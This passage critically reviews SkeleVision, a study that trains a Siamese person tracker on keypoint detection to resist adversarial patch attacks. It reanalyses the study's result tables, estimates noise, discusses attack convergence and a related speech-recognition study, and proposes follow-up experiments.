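Training a tracker on an added task is another possible defence, and it adds no computation at run time if the user discards the extra head after training. In *SkeleVision*, Das, Peng and Chau (2022) trained SiamRPN, the Siamese tracker from the previous section, to find a person's joints as well as follow the person. They concluded that this "consistently makes it harder to attack" the tracker. Their tables compare results across different attacks, weights for the added task, depths of the added head and test videos, so readers can check how far the gain depends on each.

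### Training data and the keypoint head

Few tracking datasets also label joints, so Das and colleagues combined two sources. They took more than 200,000 photographs from COCO, in which 250,000 people have up to 17 labelled keypoints, such as elbows and knees. A photograph has no second frame, so they made the template and the search region from differently altered versions of the same photograph. They also took 20 videos of people from LaSOT, a tracking benchmark, and used the first 800 frames of each for training and the next 100 for validation.

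The tracker's backbone is AlexNet, a small convolutional network that turns the template into a 6 × 6 grid with 256 features at each position. The keypoint head passes this grid through two convolutional blocks and enlarges the result into 17 maps, one per keypoint, with a score for every pixel of the template. The weight λ of the keypoint loss is 0 for the baseline and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 for the multi-task networks.

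Several of these choices make the comparison fairer. The weight of the tracking loss stays the same at every λ, all networks start from a pre-trained tracker and train for 50 epochs, and the learning rate is the one that worked best for the baseline.

### A patch without a perceptual bound

The attack places a fixed patch in the background and changes its pixels to make the tracker lose the person. Like other patch attacks, it has no limit ε on the change to a pixel. In each step, the attack updates the patch by

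x_new = x_old + α · ∇L_box,

where L_box is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of the predicted and true boxes, and α is the step size. Das and colleagues tried several step sizes and report results for 0.1 and 0.2, which did the most damage. The attack targets tracking alone, so a larger λ can't divert it towards the keypoints.

Das and colleagues used two test sets. The simulated one has 20 videos of people walking past a patch, made with the driving simulator CARLA for Armory, a test bed for research on attacks. The real one consists of the 38 videos of people in the tracking benchmark OTB2015. These videos contain no patch, so they overlaid one covering 64% of the frame and cut a moving window in it around the person, with a margin of 25 pixels. They left the first frame clean and attacked only the first 100 frames to save computation. A real attacker could not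 print a patch with a moving window, so this test is partly artificial.

### Gains on simulated video

The table shows the baseline's mIoU on the simulated videos and the gain at each λ in points.

| Step size | Steps | Baseline | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 69.5% | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 48.3% | +3.6 | +3.2 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
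| 0.1 | 20 | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.5 | +2.9 | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 32.1% | +1.0 | +5.5 | +2.6 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 26.6% | +1.6 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 24.7% | +0.5 | −2.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 21.5% | +2.9 | −0.7 | +2.1 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 20.5% | +0.5 | −2.6 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 41.0% | +4.6 | +7.1 | +7.6 | +3.7 | +8.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 37.0% | +2.7 | +2.5 | +3.0 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
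| 0.2 | 50 | 27.3% | +4.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.2 | +3.5 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 25.2% | +1.5 | +1.7 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.03 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 23.0% | +2.3 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 19.7% | +3.4 | +1.5 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 18.0% | +1.0 | +0.1 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 |

The network with λ = 0.2 beats the baseline in all 14 attacked rows, by 0.5 to 4.6 points. With λ = 1, the multi-task network beats the baseline in only eight. At step size 0.1, it leads by 4.1 points after 100 steps but trails by 2.6 points after 200.

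The weights in between show a similar pattern. Up to 100 steps, the four networks with λ from 0.4 to 1 beat the baseline in 30 of 32 comparisons. From 200 steps onwards, they beat it in five of 24. Researchers who stopped at 100 steps would have found a gain at almost every weight, and might well have recommended λ = 0.4, whose average gain up to that point is 3.4 points, compared with 2.5 for λ = 0.2.

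An attacker can choose both the number of steps and the step size, so each network's lowest score matters more than the number of rows it wins. The lowest score is 18.0% for the baseline, 19.0% for λ = 0.2, and between 16.8% and 18.0% for the other weights. Although λ = 0.2 wins 14 rows, its lowest score is only 1 point above the baseline's.

The score for λ = 1 at ten steps and step size 0.2, which produces the largest gain in the table (8.5 points), may be a mistake. It is 49.50, the same as at step size 0.1, while every other network loses between 1.1 and 7.2 points when the step size doubles at ten steps. The match could be a coincidence. The paper's table on head depth repeats 49.50 for step size 0.1, so if either entry is wrong, it is more likely the one for 0.2. If this network lost as much as the others, its gain would be between 1.2 and 7.4 points, and λ = 1 would still be ahead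 in eight rows.

### Gains on real video

Das and colleagues ran the attack on the real videos for at most 200 steps. The table shows the baseline's score and the gains for the smallest and largest non-zero weights.

| Steps | Baseline, step size 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | Baseline, step size 0.2 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.3% | +3.0 | +2.0 | 53.9% | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| 20 | 52.6% | +2.8 | +0.1 | 53.6% | +1.6 | −0.7 |
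| 50 | 48.5% | +4.3 | +2.1 | 49.2% | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 100 | 44.9% | +7.5 | +3.3 | 47.3% | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| 200 | 45.4% | +2.3 | +1.9 | 46.2% | +4.9 | +0.9 |

Here the multi-task network with λ = 0.2 wins all ten comparisons, with an average gain of 3.9 points, up from 2.3 for the same ten attacks on the simulated videos. Across all five weights, the multi-task networks win 49 of 50 comparisons.

On clean video, every multi-task network is worse than the baseline, by 0.8 points at λ = 0.2 and by up to 3.5 points at λ = 0.8. Das and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training images are higher-resolution than these videos. If the measured differences are accurate, λ = 0.2 improves the average score only when more than about one video in six is attacked.

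These results are the best evidence for the method, but the attack was tested only up to the number of steps at which most of the gains on simulated video had reversed. At step size 0.1, the score for λ = 0.2 drops by 4.7 points between 100 and 200 steps, so the attack had not converged on that network.

### The depth of the keypoint head

Das and colleagues also tried a deeper keypoint head with four convolutional blocks. They say this doubles the head's parameters, although the listed channel numbers imply an increase of about 50% if all the filters are the same size. The table shows gains from the deeper head on the simulated videos at step size 0.1.

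| Steps | λ = 0.2, shallow head | λ = 0.2, deep head | λ = 1, shallow head | λ = 1, deep head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | +0.1 | −2.6 | +2.6 | −2.2 |
| 10 | +3.6 | −3.0 | +1.3 | +7.2 |
| 20 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| 50 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +2.4 | +4.5 |
| 100 | +1.6 | +0.6 | +4.1 | +3.5 |
| 200 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 | +1.8 |

With the deep head, results are worse in four of the five comparisons under attack at λ = 0.2 and better in all five at λ = 1. Averaged over the five attacks, deepening the head lowers the gain by 2.6 points at λ = 0.2 and raises it by 3.0 points at λ = 1, an interaction of 5.5 points. Recommending λ = 0.2 is therefore of little use without describing the head.

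The deep head's gain at λ = 1 shrinks with every increase in steps, from 7.2 points to 1.8 at 200 steps, the most tested. Das and colleagues call this network the most robust overall, but it could still fall behind the baseline at 500 or 1,000 steps, as the shallow head did at 200.

The interaction also depends on how training starts. When the keypoint head was trained on its own before the joint training, deepening it raised the average gain by 0.7 points at λ = 0.2 and lowered it by 1.0 at λ = 1. The resulting interaction is −1.7 points, opposite in sign to the one without pre-training. Pre-training also made the shallow-head network at λ = 1 much worse on clean video, where it scored 5.3 points below the baseline.

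### How much could be noise

All 14 attacked rows for λ = 0.2 compare the same two networks on the same 20 videos, and Das and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a baseline that happened to train badly could produce all 14 wins. The wins are therefore weaker evidence than 14 independent ones, which chance would produce only once in 16,384 times. The results on real video make it less likely that the 20 simulated videos happened to suit λ = 0.2, but they come from the same networks, so they don't address luck in training.

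The first table gives a rough estimate of the noise. If robustness changes smoothly with λ, each score should be close to the average of the scores at the two neighbouring weights. After 500 steps of size 0.1, for example, the scores at λ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are 24.4%, 20.8% and 23.6%, so the middle score is 3.2 points below the average of the other two. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, this difference has a variance of σ² + σ²/4 + σ²/4 = 1.5σ². The table's 42 such differences are typically 1.9 points in size, which gives σ ≈ 1.5 points. A gain is the difference between two scores, so its standard deviation is about 2.2 points, the same as the average gain at λ = 0.2 on simulated video.

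This estimate is too high if the true effect of λ bends sharply, and it doesn't separate noise in training from noise in the attack. The attack's share of the noise can't be negligible, however, because some scores rise when the attack takes more steps. The baseline on real video, for example, rises from 44.92% after 100 steps to 45.40% after 200. The two sets of results contain six such increases, ranging from 0.3 to 0.9 points, and the smallest gains for λ = 0.2 are about 0.5 points. The attack probably returns its last patch instead of its best one.

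Das and colleagues compared five values of λ on the test videos, so the best one would probably beat a single baseline run even if none of them had a real effect. If they chose λ = 0.2 on the simulated videos, its gain on the real ones would be a fair test, but they don't say which experiments they ran first.

According to Armory's *Adversarial Datasets*, CARLA tracking has separate development and test sets of 20 simulated videos each. Das and colleagues used the development set, perhaps because the test set was not yet available. Results can differ considerably between the two. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a defence raised mean IoU under attack from 0.14 to 0.19 on the development videos but only from 0.15 to 0.17 on the test videos. On clean video, it gained 2 points on the development set and lost 7 on the test set. The two sets also differ in resolution, so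 sampling error may not be the only cause.

### An attack that is still improving

The longest attacks, at 1,000 steps, had not converged. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the baseline's score falls by 0.9 points at step size 0.1 and by 1.7 at step size 0.2. The score of the network with λ = 0.2 falls by 3.3 and 4.1 points respectively, which cuts its gain over the baseline from 2.9 to 0.5 points and from 3.4 to 1.0. Doubling the steps again could plausibly remove the remaining gain.

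The error could also favour the baseline. At step size 0.1, the baseline loses 1.9 points between 100 and 200 steps, while the five multi-task networks lose between 3.0 and 8.5. If the attack got stuck on the baseline, the baseline's later scores are too high and the later gains over it are too small. Determining which explanation is right would require a better attack on both kinds of network.

The attack might be improved by changing its loss. Once the predicted box no longer overlaps the person, pushing it further away raises the loss without lowering the mIoU, so the attack can keep optimising frames where the tracker has already failed. The loss also depends only on the final box. If the gradient passes only through the candidate that the tracker selected, it doesn't directly indicate how to raise another candidate's score. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness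 with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, train their defence on attacks against the classification and regression outputs together, and a similar loss would suit SiamRPN.

### Head capacity and attacker cost

Das and colleagues explain the effect of λ by the capacity of the keypoint head. A shallow head has little capacity to learn keypoints itself, so a large λ forces the backbone to specialise in them at the expense of tracking. A deep head can learn keypoints with smaller changes to the backbone, so the backbone needs a larger λ to learn robust features. If so, the best λ should increase with head depth, and the results without pre-training fit that prediction. This would also explain why λ and head depth interact less with pre-training, since a head that already detects keypoints has less need to change the backbone.

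The evidence for this explanation is limited. The study tested the deep head at only two non-zero weights, so its best λ is unknown. For the shallow head, the advantage of λ = 0.2 over λ = 1 comes mostly from attacks of 200 steps or more, but the study ran no attacks longer than 200 steps on the deep head. It also didn't measure the backbone's features or the relative size of the two gradients.

They also argue that a network that takes more steps to fool requires more computation to attack. The baseline's score is 21.5% after 500 steps of size 0.1, and I estimate from the table that the λ = 0.2 network would reach that level after roughly 900. This is a real increase in computation, but a minor one for an attacker who can design the patch in advance.

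The extra effort the attack needs might come from its update rule. As written, the formula multiplies α by the gradient itself, so shorter gradients move the patch less in each step. If training on keypoints halved the gradients, the tracker would behave like the baseline attacked with half the step size. The results are compatible with this, since across the seven numbers of steps, the scores for λ = 0.2 at step size 0.2 are on average only 0.5 points below the baseline's at step size 0.1. An attacker could compensate by taking larger steps. This explanation fails if the released code uses only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does.

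The tables support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. One network trained with λ = 0.2 and a shallow head was harder to attack than one baseline network within the steps tested, on both sets of videos. Most other weights helped only against shorter attacks on the simulated videos. It is unknown whether λ = 0.2 helps once the attack converges, or in a new training run. Keypoint detection was the only added task, so the results also can't show whether its similarity to person tracking matters.

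### A companion study and later work

In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) tested the same idea on speech recognition. Their attack adds faint noise to a recording so that the system transcribes a sentence of the attacker's choice. They measured the word error rate relative to that sentence, so a higher number means a less successful attack. The baseline was a network with a single decoder, which produces the transcript piece by piece.

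Adding accent classification improved robustness only at some weights. A higher error rate here means the attack was less successful. With 30% of the total weight on the accent task, the error rate was 4.3 points higher than the baseline's after 500 attack steps and 8.0 points higher after 2,000. With 10%, it was 2.5 to 3.8 points lower. The gain at 30% grew with more steps, unlike most of the gains in tracking. But this attack had not converged either, since the baseline's error rate was still falling over the last 500 steps, from 57.6 to 49.8.

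Adding a second transcription head made the system harder to attack if the user discarded the head after training, but much easier to attack if it remained in use. This head used CTC, a method that labels short slices of audio and merges the labels into text. With equal weights for the CTC head and the decoder, and no accent task, the error rate after 2,000 steps was 63.3 when only the decoder produced the transcript and 20.4 when both heads did, compared with 49.8 for the baseline. SkeleVision's keypoint head plays no part in tracking, so it corresponds to the favourable case, in which the CTC head is discarded.

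The two studies differ on which task to add. Das and colleagues chose keypoints because they are semantically close to person tracking, whereas Das and Chau found that combining transcription with a semantically different task, accent classification, worked best. Neither study compares semantically close and distant tasks with all else equal.

No one appears to have published a replication of SkeleVision. Wu and colleagues instead used a network that cleans each image before it reaches the tracker, and tested it with adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still treated the choice of auxiliary tasks as an open question, and suggested that a separate backbone for each task may be more robust than a shared one. Das and colleagues cite Ghamizi and colleagues in support of multi-task robustness but don't mention the reservations described earlier.

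### The smallest experiment that would decide

The easiest next step is to attack the original networks again, which requires no new training if they still exist. Researchers would attack the baseline and the λ = 0.2 network for 2,000 and then 4,000 steps, keep the best patch found so far, and divide each gradient by its length so that steps are the same size for both networks. They would try at least three step sizes, including the 0.02 that Armory used for its baseline, and add a loss that also targets the candidate scores. For each video, they would record the lowest IoU from any attack. The attack is long enough when doubling the number of steps again changes neither network's mean IoU by more than about half a point.

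If the gain disappears, these two networks differ only in how much computation it takes to attack them. Researchers would measure that difference by counting the attack steps needed to bring each network below a fixed mIoU, such as 25%, using the step size that works fastest on each.

If the gain survives, the remaining question is whether it belongs to the method or to one lucky network. That requires new training runs, but only at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, because the published results have already selected the weight. It also requires new videos. The standard error of the average gain is approximately

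√(2σ²/n + s²/V),

where n is the number of training runs per method, V is the number of videos, and s is the standard deviation of the gain between videos. With the rough estimate of σ = 1.5 from above and an assumed s of 8 points, the standard errors are:

| Runs per method | Videos | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 |

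Only the last design could reliably distinguish a gain of about 2 points from zero. It needs 20 training runs of a small tracker and 100 videos, which could be Armory's 20 test videos and 80 new ones from the simulator. The attacks would take most of the computation. With 100 frames per video and 4,000 steps, they require 800 million passes through the tracker for a single step size and loss. It therefore makes sense to run the longer attack on the existing networks first. A first batch of runs would also provide measured values of σ and s to replace the assumed ones.

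A 95% interval entirely above zero would support the method for this tracker and this kind of patch. An interval entirely below 2 points would rule out a gain as large as the published average on simulated video. If the interval includes both zero and 2 points, the researchers need more runs or more videos, depending on which term in the formula is larger. To test the capacity explanation as well, they would need 30 more training runs, covering the deep head at λ = 0.2 and λ = 1 and the shallow head at λ = 1.
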